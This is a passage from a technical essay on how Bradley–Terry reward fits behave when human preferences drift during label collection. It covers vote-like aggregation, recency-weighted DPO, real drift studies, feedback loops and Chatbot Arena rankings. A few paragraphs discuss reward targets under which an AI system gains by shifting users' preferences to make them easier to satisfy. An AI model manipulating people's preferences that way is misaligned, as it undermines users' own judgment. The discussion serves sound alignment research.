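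In the example, X already wins 97% of its comparisons in the first period. If its utility in that period were 50 instead of 5, its average utility would be 25, more than twelve times Y's. But X's win total would rise only from 1,167 to 1,194, while Y's would fall to 1,246, so Y would still rank first.

### Resisting extremes and outvoting minorities

The main argument for discounting intensity is that it limits how much a bad period can distort the result. Each period's contribution to a win share lies between zero and that period's share of the labels. A confusing instruction that affected 2% of the labels could change an option's win share by at most two percentage points, however extreme the resulting answers were, but it could change the option's average utility by any amount.

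A vote also favours broadly acceptable options. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as rewarding breadth of support over depth, so it tends to choose a compromise that no group strongly opposes. They also report the classic complaint that this favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of different lengths. There are three equally common types of people:

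| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest win share. Two of the three types prefer them to short ones, and two prefer them to long ones. The types could equally be three periods in which a company asked for long summaries, then short ones, and then expressed a mild preference for medium ones.

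The reversal is tiny with these numbers. Medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons, and their fitted score is 0.013 higher than the others'. The reversal becomes substantial if the labellers are more careful. Tripling all the utilities raises the medium summaries' win rate to 63.5% and the fitted gap to 0.55, even though their average utility is now one unit lower than the others'. Stronger preferences move the vote closer to a purely ordinal one, in which medium wins two thirds of its comparisons. Even small errors can matter in training. Halpern and colleagues note that a developer who optimizes hard against the reward can turn a slight difference in scores into a large difference in how often the model gives each response.

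A more serious objection, which the Pell Grant example also illustrates, is that a large group with a weak preference can outvote a small group with a great deal at stake. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people give one response a utility of 0.5 and a second response a utility of 1. The remaining 10% also give the first response 0.5, but they find the second offensive and give it −10. The second response's average utility is −0.1, but it wins 56% of the comparisons, so the fitted model scores it 0.24 higher than the first.

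The same labels could come from one group of people over time. Suppose the second response contains a joke that people usually find mildly funny, but a tenth of the labels come from the weeks after a disaster that makes the joke offensive. The fitted model would still score the second response higher than the first.

### One person as several voters

Each period's vote is weighted by its share of the labels, whereas in most elections every voter has one vote. In the X, Y, Z example, the first period's labels favour X and the second's favour Y. X comes first overall if the first period supplies more than 54.6% of the labels. If the company collected 10,000 labels in the second period, it would need about 12,000 in the first for X to come first.

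*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly notes that when different evaluators are pooled, the fitted score reflects the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function, so it isn't a neutral measure of human preference. An analyst who knows the dates could reweight the labels to give every period an equal vote, but would then have to decide where one period ends and the next begins. Splitting a year of stable preferences into twelve monthly periods would give that year twelve votes. The undated fit avoids this problem because it counts individual labels rather than periods, so dividing a period in two doesn't change its total weight.

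The candidates also differ from those in an election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites an objection by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an enormous range of responses and changes while developers collect the data. Later labellers may therefore judge responses that earlier ones never saw, which would violate the theorem's assumption of equal comparison rates.

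Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers may gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under the Borda count. This warning applies only in part when the voters are periods. If the first period's labellers wanted X to win, they could reverse their answers about Y and Z. Y's total would fall from 1,270 to 889 and Z's would rise to 944, leaving X first with 1,167. But they would have to foresee that Y would later be X's main rival. People whose tastes drift gradually are unlikely to know this, though labellers who had heard about the next set of instructions might.

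The analogy to a vote is weakest when preferences change permanently. A compromise among citizens makes sense because all of them will be governed by it, and a compromise among periods makes similar sense if the preference states recur, as they would with the days of the week, because the model will serve people in every one of them. But if the second period's preferences in the X, Y, Z example are permanent, people will keep choosing Z over X 73% of the time, while the fit still ranks X above Z because of labels from a period that won't return.

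## The view that the limit is an outdated estimate of current preferences

People use a language model after the developer has finished collecting labels. If preferences have changed permanently, those users want roughly what labellers wanted in the final period, so the natural target is the latest preference state, $u^{(T)}$. On this view, earlier labels are old measurements of preferences that have since changed, and the difference between $\theta^*$ and $u^{(T)}$ is bias. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) make this case for language models in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, objecting that ordinary training gives outdated labels as much weight as fresh ones and treats the disagreement between them as noise.

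More labels in the same proportions do not reduce the bias. Suppose the gap between the detailed and the brief answer moves from +3 to −1, and each period supplies half of the labels. The detailed answer then wins 61.1% of the pooled comparisons, so the fitted gap is 0.45. This is 1.45 above the current gap and favours the detailed answer, although people now prefer the brief one. Increasing the number of labels from 10,000 to a million reduces the standard error from about 0.02 to 0.002, but the estimate still converges to 0.45.

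### How long an old preference lasts

The fitted preference turns over when the pooled frequency passes one half. Write the old gap as $a$ and the new one as $-b$, with both letters positive, and let $w$ be the new labels' share of the pool. Since $\sigma(x) - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12\tanh(x/2)$, the turning point is where

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{\tanh(a/2)}{\tanh(b/2)}.$$

If the preference gap for the old answer changes from +3 to −1, the fit favours the new answer only once new labels outnumber old ones by more than 1.96 to 1, or make up more than about 66% of the pool. If a company collects labels at a steady rate and preferences change this way after one year, the fit will keep favouring the old answer for almost two more years.

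| Old gap | New gap | New share at which the fit reverses | New share at which the average gap reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 66% | 75% |
| 10 | −1 | 68% | 91% |
| 3 | −0.2 | 90% | 94% |
| 1 | −3 | 34% | 25% |

A very strong old preference hardly delays the reversal, because the old labels can at most all favor the same option. The delay is much longer when the new preference is weak, because each new label is then nearly random and does little to offset the old ones.

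The fitted gap remains biased toward the old preference even after its sign has reversed. If the true gap changes from +3 to −1, the fitted gap is −0.68 when 90% of the labels are new and −0.97 when 99% are.

A developer should still keep old labels in some cases. Suppose the gap has only fallen from 1.1 to 1.0, and 200 of 2,000 labels are recent. A fit to all the labels has a bias of 0.09 and a standard error of 0.05, for a typical error of 0.10. A fit to only the recent labels has almost no bias, but its standard error is 0.16, so keeping the old labels gives a better estimate. With ten times as many labels of both kinds, the typical error is 0.09 for the fit to all the labels and 0.05 for the fit to the recent ones, so discarding the old labels is better. The case for discarding old labels therefore gets stronger as data accumulate.

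### Weighting recent labels more heavily

Son and colleagues discount old labels instead of discarding them. They multiply the log loss on each label by $\gamma^{k}$, where $k$ is the label's age in time steps and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. They apply this to direct preference optimization (DPO) and call the result NS-DPO, for "non-stationary". Weighting recent labels more heavily changes each period's share of the total weight, and so changes the pseudo-true parameter.

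If preferences change at step 81 of 100, with equally many labels at each step, the new labels make up 20% of the pool. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a value that Son and colleagues use, they receive 65% of the weight. If the gap changes from +3 to −1, this weighting lowers the fitted gap from 1.49 to 0.05, which is still slightly positive. The weighting also adds noise, making the fit roughly as noisy as an unweighted fit to 39 of the 100 steps.

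Son and colleagues also prove a guarantee for models that are linear in $d$ features. Preferences can change in any way, provided that the total change is at most $B$ and every step has enough labels. With $n$ labels and a discount tuned to $B$, the expected loss of reward under current preferences is at most on the order of $d\,B^{1/2}n^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. Comparable bounds for fixed preferences shrink faster, like $n^{-1/2}$. If preferences keep changing by a fixed amount per step, $B$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the bound grows too and gives no guarantee.

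### Son and colleagues' experiments

Son and colleagues simulated all of the drift in their experiments and used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, from 2023, as their language model. They measured reward accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the trained model's implied utilities and the current labels rank the same response higher. Guessing would score 50%.

For sudden changes, they took prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and labelled them with two existing reward models. PairRM labelled the pairs before the change, which came at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100, and ArmoRM labelled the later pairs and the test set. The researchers also varied the share of training pairs on which the two models disagree, from 50% to 100%. They ran a similar test on prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, where the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness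 to rewarding safety.

When the labels changed on at most 70% of pairs, NS-DPO and ordinary DPO did about equally well. When they changed on more pairs and the switch came late, ordinary DPO trailed NS-DPO by up to 20 points. We should expect this from the turnover calculation. If two consistent labellers disagree on every pair, a fit that ignores dates learns the answers of whichever one supplied more labels. With a switch at step 81, the old labeller supplied four times as many as the new one. A discount of 0.95 gives the new labeller 65% of the weight, which is enough to reverse the fit when both are equally consistent.

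To test gradual change, Son and colleagues used survey questions about global issues. The labels followed American opinion for the first third of the steps, moved steadily towards the opinion of Germany, Japan or Brazil during the middle third, and stayed there. They kept only responses whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries, which makes the drift larger than it would be across all the questions. Stationary methods scored around 55% on the second country's opinions, while NS-DPO scored above 60%. Adding the time step to the prompt, which should in principle let one model learn different preferences for different dates, hardly improved on ordinary DPO.

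In the experiment on helpfulness and safety, the researchers set the discount using the date of the switch, which a developer would not normally know. For a switch at step 81, their formula gives $\gamma = 0.76$, which puts over 99% of the weight on the new labels. But the exact discount may not matter much. In a smaller simulation with linear utilities, accuracy stayed above 80% for discounts from 0.5 to 0.97.

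These experiments show that discounting recovers the latest preferences when the experiment defines those as the right answer. We can't learn from them how fast real preferences change, and tests of later methods have the same limitation. For example, *PEARL* (2026) simulates users whose rewards either invert abruptly or shift over three rounds of training and then stay fixed.

### Dated labels from real people

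*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that feedback given during an interaction may miss how users' evaluations develop afterwards, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for preference datasets that cover longer periods. A few studies have now followed real people over time.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing for outdated estimates. In the study, 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard.

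Keswani and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a neural network to each person's answers from one session and tested it on the later ones. For the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions. Constant random inconsistency would make a model equally inaccurate at every later date, so the rise suggests that something about these people's choices shifted within days. The increases were smaller for everyone else.

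Votes on language models suggest the opposite. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters could pick either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. But among the votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share had no trend, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points for its total change over more than seven months.

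A Bradley–Terry model fit to the 2024 votes that picked a winner, ignoring their dates, would therefore hardly be out of date, at least on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changes on individual pairs could have cancelled out. The stronger model's share also fell in 2023, when there were few votes.

The fitted gap also depends on how ties and "both are bad" votes are counted. Chen and colleagues count each one as half a win for each model when they compute ratings. Suppose the stronger model always wins 66.5% of the decisive votes, but decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, a drop about as large as the one in 2024. The fitted gap then shrinks from 0.47 to 0.37, even though voters who choose a winner favor the stronger model as often as before.

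Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) measured how often life events change people's preferences in *HorizonBench*. Over 13 weeks, 160 people rated everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, including six that they expected a planned experience to affect. After 17.5% of these experiences, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. Changes this large were the exception, but a preference label collected before one could be badly wrong afterwards.

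Li and colleagues used these rates to generate six-month chat histories for simulated users, then tested whether 25 language models could work out what each user currently wanted. When a preference had changed, every model chose the outdated answer more often than it would have if its mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong answers. The models read the whole history in order rather than fitting one set of utilities to it, so outdated estimates can also arise without pooled fitting.

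### Whether current preferences deserve priority

Calling the difference between $\theta^*$ and $u^{(T)}$ a bias assumes that the latest preferences are the right target. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, question this with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later asks it to forget that and order fast food. It is not clear that the assistant should follow this latest preference.

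Carroll and colleagues model situations in which a person's reward function can change and the AI's actions can influence the change. They compare eight targets that an AI system could pursue, and find that each either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful. Five of them have fairly direct counterparts when a developer has dated labels:

| Target | Preferences that judge each action | Counterpart for dated labels |
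|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at that moment | A separate fit for each period, used only in that period |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | A fit to the last period |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | A fit to the first period |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held at that time without the AI | A fit to labels from people the AI has not influenced |
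| Privileged reward | One set that the developer judges to be correct | A fit to whichever labels best reflect that set |

The pooled fit is none of these. Carroll and colleagues say in an appendix that a reward function learned from feedback given at different times would be a mixture of the person's states and "very hard to analyze" in their framework.

The argument for the final reward is that people usually refine their judgments over time. The objection is that this reward ignores what they wanted earlier, so a system gains by making them easier to satisfy. The initial reward removes that direct incentive, but it can lock people into old preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question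 them.

The other three targets mostly restrict how a system may plan or influence people. One of them, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every preference state the person could reach. A developer with dated labels could apply a similarly cautious test by fitting each period separately and making only changes that don't lower utility under any period's fit. In the example with gaps of +3 and −1, switching a chatbot from detailed answers to brief ones would fail this test.

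Son and colleagues place their own method between two of the targets. They prioritize present preferences, but even a perfect estimate of $u^{(T)}$ starts to go out of date on the day of deployment, because a model that stays fixed after training will serve later users according to past preferences.

Whether recency weighting helps also depends on why people's answers changed. In the kidney study, the people with the most consistent answers relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide and recency weighting would do harm. Or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the later answers are better and recency weighting would help. The choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

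Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object to aligning a system with any snapshot of preferences, whatever its date. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and values, and argue that a snapshot can misrepresent the longer-lasting ones. A recent label may record only a passing want. One constraint they propose, "reflective endorsement", allows a system to act only in ways the person would not regret too much, judged by their final preferences.

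This evaluates the whole course of events by the latest preferences, so it faces the same objection as the final reward, that a system could satisfy it by influencing the preferences of the person who will judge. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with other constraints, including limits on manipulation. They also criticize ParetoUD because doing nothing always passes its test and may often be the only option that does.

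Chen and colleagues, who found that standards had risen, recommend that platforms report both a measure of current satisfaction and one tied to a fixed standard. In their view, the current measure should reflect any real growth in users' needs, but a developer can't use it to tell whether the product itself has changed.

### When the fitted system changes preferences

Using the latest labels is riskiest when the system has helped to produce the preferences behind them. Suppose that people who haven't used a chatbot prefer detailed answers by a gap of 1. The chatbot gives more detailed answers the higher its fitted gap $d$ is, and its users get used to them, so their gap becomes $1 + d$. The developer regularly refits the model to equal numbers of labels from the two groups. The fitted gap stops changing when

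$$\sigma(d) = \tfrac12\,\sigma(1) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(1+d).$$

Clearing the fractions reduces this to $\sinh d = 2\sinh 1$, which gives $d \approx 1.59$. Starting from a fitted gap of 1, successive refits give 1.42, 1.55, 1.58 and 1.59. When the fitted gap reaches 1.59, the users' own gap is 2.59. With a single pair, the model always fits the pooled labels exactly, so one can't tell from the fit that the chatbot has changed anyone's preferences.

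Giving the users' labels more weight makes the drift worse. If they receive 90% of the weight, the fitted gap settles at 3.16. If the developer uses only their labels, as the case for current preferences implies it should, each refit adds 1 to the gap, which grows without limit. Weaker influence on users would reduce the drift. If their preferences moved by only half of the fitted gap, the gap would settle at 2 even when the developer used only their labels.

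Economists and computer scientists have studied such feedback in general. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo's *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (2016) considers people who act on a possibly misspecified model when their actions affect the data they see. In equilibrium, their beliefs assign probability only to parameters that minimize KL divergence from the data their actions generate. The fitted gap of 1.59 has the same property, since it is the pseudo-true parameter for a pool that it helped to create.

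In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that result from deploying it. They prove that repeated refitting converges to a stable model when the loss is smooth and curved enough and the data depend weakly enough on the model. In the chatbot example with equal shares, each refit near the stable point reduces the distance to it to about 23% of what it was.

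They also distinguish a stable model from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest loss once its effect on the data is taken into account. Here the optimal gap is about 2.06, with an expected log loss of 0.443 per label, compared with 0.455 at the stable gap. The loss is lower because the larger gap strengthens users' preferences, which makes them easier to predict. A developer who minimized log loss with full knowledge of the chatbot's influence would therefore push users' preferences further than one who kept refitting. Under Carroll and colleagues' natural shifts target, the right gap would be 1 throughout, but to estimate it the developer would need labels from people who had not used the chatbot.

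## How the limit depends on which options were compared and when

When preferences change, the limit depends on how often and when each pair of options was compared, and collecting more labels in the same way doesn't remove this dependence. If the model can't match every pair's win frequency, the fit gives more weight to pairs that were compared more often. Timing matters because a pair's pooled win frequency reflects only the periods in which people compared that pair.

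### An opponent that improves

Suppose labellers compare three answers, A, B and C, over two periods that each supply half of the labels. A has a utility of 0 throughout, and B is slightly better at 0.5. C is laid out as a table, which labellers dislike in the first period and like in the second, so its utility rises from −2 to +2. Labellers compare A with C only in the first period and B with C only in the second, and they never compare A with B.

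A beats C by a gap of 2, and B loses to C by 1.5. The model has two free gaps and two win frequencies to fit, so it matches both exactly and puts A above B by 3.5. It predicts that 97% of people would prefer A to B, although 62% would prefer B in each period.

The fit compares A and B through C and treats C's utility as constant, but that utility rose by 4 between the two measurements. A's apparent lead over B is that rise minus B's true lead of 0.5, so any rise above 0.5 would have put A ahead.

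Adding direct comparisons between A and B reduces the error slowly. Suppose the company adds them until all three pairs are equally frequent. In the pooled data, B then beats A 62% of the time, A beats C 88% of the time and C beats B 82% of the time. These majorities form a cycle, even though neither period's preferences do. A has the most wins, so the fit still scores it 0.62 above B. Their scores become equal only when direct comparisons make up 59% of all the labels.

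| Comparison design | A's fitted lead over B | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|
| A–C in period one, B–C in period two | 3.5 | A, C, B |
| The same, with equally many A–B comparisons | 0.62 | A, C, B |
| All pairs equally often in both periods | −0.40 | B, C, A |

Labellers ranked the answers B, A, C in the first period and C, B, A in the second. The first two designs produce the order A, C, B, which no labeller held in either period.

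This example is hard to reconcile with three of the four views, because B has the highest average utility, B would beat A in a vote in both periods, and the latest preferences put A last. The fit is still a matrix-weighted average of the periods' utilities, but the first period's weights cover only the gap between A and C, and the second's cover only the gap between B and C. The example is consistent with the summary view, because the first design's fit reproduces the pooled labels perfectly, although that fit is unreliable for a pair that nobody compared.

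### When a shared order survives pooling

In the voting view, whether the fitted model satisfies unanimity depends on this timing. The model is guaranteed to preserve an order that holds in every period if all pairs are compared equally often and with the same mix of periods.

Suppose option $i$ has a higher utility than option $j$ in every period. With the same period weights $w_t$ for all pairs, their pooled frequencies against any third option $k$ are

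$$P_{ik} = \sum_t w_t\,\sigma\!\left(u^{(t)}_i-u^{(t)}_k\right), \qquad P_{jk} = \sum_t w_t\,\sigma\!\left(u^{(t)}_j-u^{(t)}_k\right).$$

Each term in the first sum is larger than the matching term in the second, so $P_{ik} > P_{jk}$. Option $i$ also beats $j$ more than half the time, so it has the higher win share and the fit ranks it above $j$.

The term-by-term comparison fails if the two sums have different weights. In the example, A against C has all its weight on the first period, and B against C has all its weight on the second. Making the pairs equally frequent doesn't change that, so A stayed ahead in the second design.

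The guarantee covers only the order of options that are ranked the same way in every period. It doesn't preserve the size of the gap between them, which shrank from 0.5 to 0.40 even in the balanced design, and it doesn't determine how the fit ranks options whose order differs between periods.

As with the win-share theorem, exact equality isn't needed if a platform draws the two options in each comparison independently and each option's chance of appearing stays the same over time. But platforms often match similar options on purpose. Independent draws would give a correlation of about zero between opponents' ratings, whereas Tang and colleagues found positive correlations in seven of their eight datasets, including 0.57 for Scrabble, 0.40 for online chess and 0.37 for votes on language models.

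### Uneven frequencies

A shared order can also disappear when every pair has the same mix of periods but some pairs are missing. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players whose win probabilities never change but don't follow a Bradley–Terry model. The players still have a clear order, because the probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Only four pairs ever meet, equally often:

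| Match | First player's win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 99% |
| 2 against 4 | 70% |
| 4 against 5 | 51% |
| 3 against 5 | 99% |

Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, but they never play each other. The fit links them through players 4 and 5. Player 2 is somewhat better than 4, who is about as good as 5, while player 3 almost always beats 5. With unlimited data, the fit gives player 3 a rating of 4.60 and player 2 a rating of 0.89.

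Confidence intervals do not reveal this. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the 90% bootstrap intervals were 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3 and 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2. The researchers conclude that the difference between two ratings can have the wrong sign even when their confidence intervals do not overlap.

Changing preferences can produce the same kind of error. Suppose answers K, L and N have constant utilities of 4.5, 4 and 0, while M's utility rises from 0 to 4 halfway through. People compare K with M, M with N, and L with N, equally often in both periods. L's fitted gap over N is 4, which is correct. K and N are never compared directly, so K's fitted gap over N is the sum of K's gap over M and M's gap over N. Each of these pools a strong preference with a weak one, giving log-odds of 1.42 and 1.05, for a total of 2.47. The fit therefore puts L above K by 1.53, although K was better by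 0.5 the whole time and only M's utility changed.

One might hope that comparing every pair at least sometimes would solve the problem. Shirali and colleagues show that it doesn't. They consider two equally common types of people, who could just as well be two periods with equal shares:

| Response | First type's utility | Second type's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
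| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first two responses appear equally often. If the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, the fit ranks the second response highest. If the third's share rises to 4%, the fit ranks the first response highest. The researchers stress that this happens even with unlimited data and coverage of all pairs.

This happens because the first two responses are almost tied in direct comparisons, where the second wins 50.2% of the time. Against the third response, the first wins 57.5% of the time and the second 52.0%. This difference matters more as the third appears more often, and the first response overtakes the second when the third's share reaches 3.7%. The average utilities don't depend on the sampling rates, and the second response always has the highest.

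The example shows that small changes in sampling can change the order, but it doesn't show that the effect is large. In the fitted model, the second response leads by about 0.004 before the change, and the first leads by less than 0.001 after it. Even if all three responses appear equally often, the first leads by only 0.07.

Their example based on real opinions needs a bigger change in sampling to change the winner. They used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, on a four-point scale from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then calculated each option's win share. With uniform sampling, the third point on the scale had the highest win share, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely"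 had the highest average utility. When the researchers moved a fifth of the sampling probability to different options, the winner by win share changed. The respondents never compared the options in pairs, so the result depends on the choice model used to infer the utilities. The researchers also selected this question from a larger set of surveys.

### Utilities that share features

A reward model that calculates utilities from shared features may not preserve an order that all voters agree on, even when every pair of options is compared equally often. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) for rewards that are linear in fixed features. Each voter in their proof also ranks the options according to some linear reward.

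Even so, minimizing log loss can violate Pareto optimality, which requires respecting unanimous preferences. The same is true of any convex loss that never falls as disagreement with a voter grows, provided that some reward gap has a lower loss than a tie. It is also true of strictly convex losses that sometimes fall as disagreement grows. Switching from log loss to hinge loss, for instance, wouldn't rule out the violation.

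A version of their construction starts with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two thirds of the voters rank them $a$, $b$, $c$, and the rest rank them in reverse. Each of the three pairs then has the same two-thirds majority, so the fitted reward gap from $a$ to $b$ equals the gap from $b$ to $c$. Solving the matching condition gives a gap of about 0.47. Only one pair of coefficients produces these rewards, about 0.47 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

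*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the proof depends on two candidates that differ by a vanishing amount. Suppose we add a near-copy of each response, and the copy of $c$ has slightly less of the first feature and more of the second by the same amount, so its features are $(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$. If the majority's coefficients are (1, 2) and the minority's are (−2, 1), both groups prefer the copy to $c$. But the near-copies barely affect the fitted coefficients, which give the copy a reward of about $-0.47\varepsilon$, below $c$'s reward of zero.

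With a separate utility for each option, the fit could raise the copy slightly above $c$ without changing anything else. With two shared coefficients, any such change also moves the rewards of $a$ and $b$, where the gaps are far larger. If the majority and minority are two periods with consistent labellers, the fit reverses a preference that held throughout collection, even though the design is perfectly balanced.

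Ge and colleagues also show that counting only the majority answer for each pair doesn't solve the problem, since every linear rule that uses majorities alone can violate Pareto optimality. They instead propose a voting rule that imposes unanimous preferences as constraints. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that had fewer violations than the linear Bradley–Terry model on both synthetic and real preference data. Near-copies of a response, or "clones", also affect how often that kind of response appears in comparisons. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites earlier work that made the fit robust to clones by reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss.

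### Reweighting in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a useful practical case because its operators choose which models to compare, publish a Bradley–Terry ranking and have specified what that ranking should estimate. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define the target in *Chatbot Arena* as the coefficients that minimize expected log loss when, by default, all pairs of models are equally likely to be compared. They say this target makes sense even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, and they cite Huber and White for the standard errors.

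The votes don't come from a uniform design. At the time of the paper, the operators concentrated votes on models of similar strength, where the ranking was least certain. They also proposed an adaptive rule that chooses each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval. To recover the uniform target, they divide each vote's loss by the probability $P(a)$ of showing that pair $a$:

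$$\hat\xi = \arg\min_{\xi} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{P(A_n)}\,\ell_n(\xi),$$

where $A_n$ is the pair shown for vote $n$ and $\ell_n$ is the log loss. A vote on a pair that appears 1% of the time counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair that appears 10% of the time, so both pairs have the same total weight. Without this correction, a new rule for choosing pairs could change the ranking even if nobody's opinion changed.

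The formula corrects for how often each pair was compared, but not for when. It gives a pair's votes the same weight on every date, so the pair's win frequency still depends on when people saw it. Applied to A, B and C with unequal numbers of votes, the correction would give the same result as the second design in the table, where A leads B by 0.62.

Chiang and colleagues estimate each pair's win rate by dividing by $P_t(a)$, the probability of showing pair $a$ at time $t$. Using these time-specific probabilities in the ranking too would be a small change that also corrects for timing, because each pair would have the same expected weight at every date. All pairs would then have equal total weight and the same mix of periods, which is the condition for the ranking to preserve a shared order.

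This reweighting works only if every pair always has some chance of appearing, because dividing by a probability can give more weight to rare votes but can't replace votes that nobody could cast. Frauen and colleagues need a similar assumption to estimate their ranking scores, even though they define those scores by preference probabilities and not by how often pairs appear. The assumption fails when a model has left the platform or hasn't yet joined it.

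### Retired models and changing prompts

Most models on Chatbot Arena leave the comparison pool. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 243 public models and found that 205 averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, although the operators officially listed only 47 as retired. The prompts also changed. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and the share in Russian went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that left early was therefore judged on a different mix of prompts from one that stayed.

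To see how this could affect the ranking, Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles between four models, A, B, C and D, on two kinds of task. The first 1,000 battles used mostly Task 1, and the second 1,000 shifted gradually towards Task 2. Each pair had its own win rate for each task. For example, B beat D 90% of the time on Task 1 but 20% on Task 2. In one scenario all four models competed throughout, and in the other D was removed after the first 1,000 battles. The researchers then ran Chatbot Arena's published code on the results.

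Retiring D changed the whole ranking, lowering A and D and raising B and C relative to the scenario without retirement. B benefits because it is never compared with D on Task 2, where it would have done poorly, so its record against D stays at the 90% from Task 1.

We can work out the large-sample rankings from the published win rates in a simplified version, where the first phase contains only Task 1, the second contains only Task 2, available models meet equally often, and a tie counts as half a win:

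| Votes | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Task 1 only, all models | B, C, A, D |
| Task 2 only, all models | A, D, B, C |
| Both tasks, no retirement | A, B, D, C |
| Both tasks, D retires after Task 1 | B, A, C, D |

The last two rows match the simulation in the direction of every change. Giving all pairs equal total weight doesn't help, since the last row's ranking is still B, A, C, D. The votes on D against its rivals all come from Task 1, whatever weight they get in the fit.

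Singh and colleagues describe the ranking without retirement as the true one. It is better defined, because every pair is compared on the same mix of tasks, but it also depends on that mix. Neither task alone produces this ranking, and someone who cares only about Task 2 would want D ranked second instead of third.

In another simulation, they gave seven models fixed ratings and generated 2,000 battles from the Bradley–Terry formula. When few pairs of models met, the fit ranked four of the models wrongly. Because the battles follow the formula being fitted, more of them would correct the ranking, as long as the comparisons link all seven models. In the simulation with retirement, by contrast, more battles of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

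The retirement simulation shows that the problem can occur, but the researchers chose win rates that reverse sharply between tasks, and they didn't estimate how much retirements had changed any actual score. The effect on the real leaderboard may be much smaller, given that Chen and colleagues found no average trend in the decisive votes of 2024.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several claims, including the share of open models on the platform and the size of the advantage from testing many versions privately, but it doesn't dispute the simulation of retired models. LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users, and promised to explain more clearly how models are retired and to mark the retired ones.

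Readers would learn from such a label that D's score rests on old votes, but not that those votes also affect the ranking of the models still competing. B, for instance, ranks above A partly because of its early wins against D.

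## What comparison labels can reveal about changing preferences

A developer who suspects that preferences changed during data collection may want to confirm it, and then estimate average utility or current preferences instead of the pseudo-true parameter. Whether the developer can do this from the labels depends mostly on what was recorded with them.

### Histories that produce the same labels

Without dates or names, a label contains only a pair of options and a winner. A pool of such labels reveals only how often each pair appears and how often each option in the pair wins. If two histories of preferences produce the same frequencies, no method can distinguish them from the labels, however many there are.

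In each of the following histories, labellers choose the detailed answer over the brief one 69.0% of the time overall, so the fitted gap is 0.80.

| Gap in favour of the detailed answer | Average gap | Latest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 throughout | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 for the first half, then 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 for the first half, then 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.45 for the first three quarters, then −12 | −1.16 | −12 |

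The undated labels therefore don't show whether preferences changed or in which direction. They don't even show which answer people prefer now, or which one had the higher average utility.

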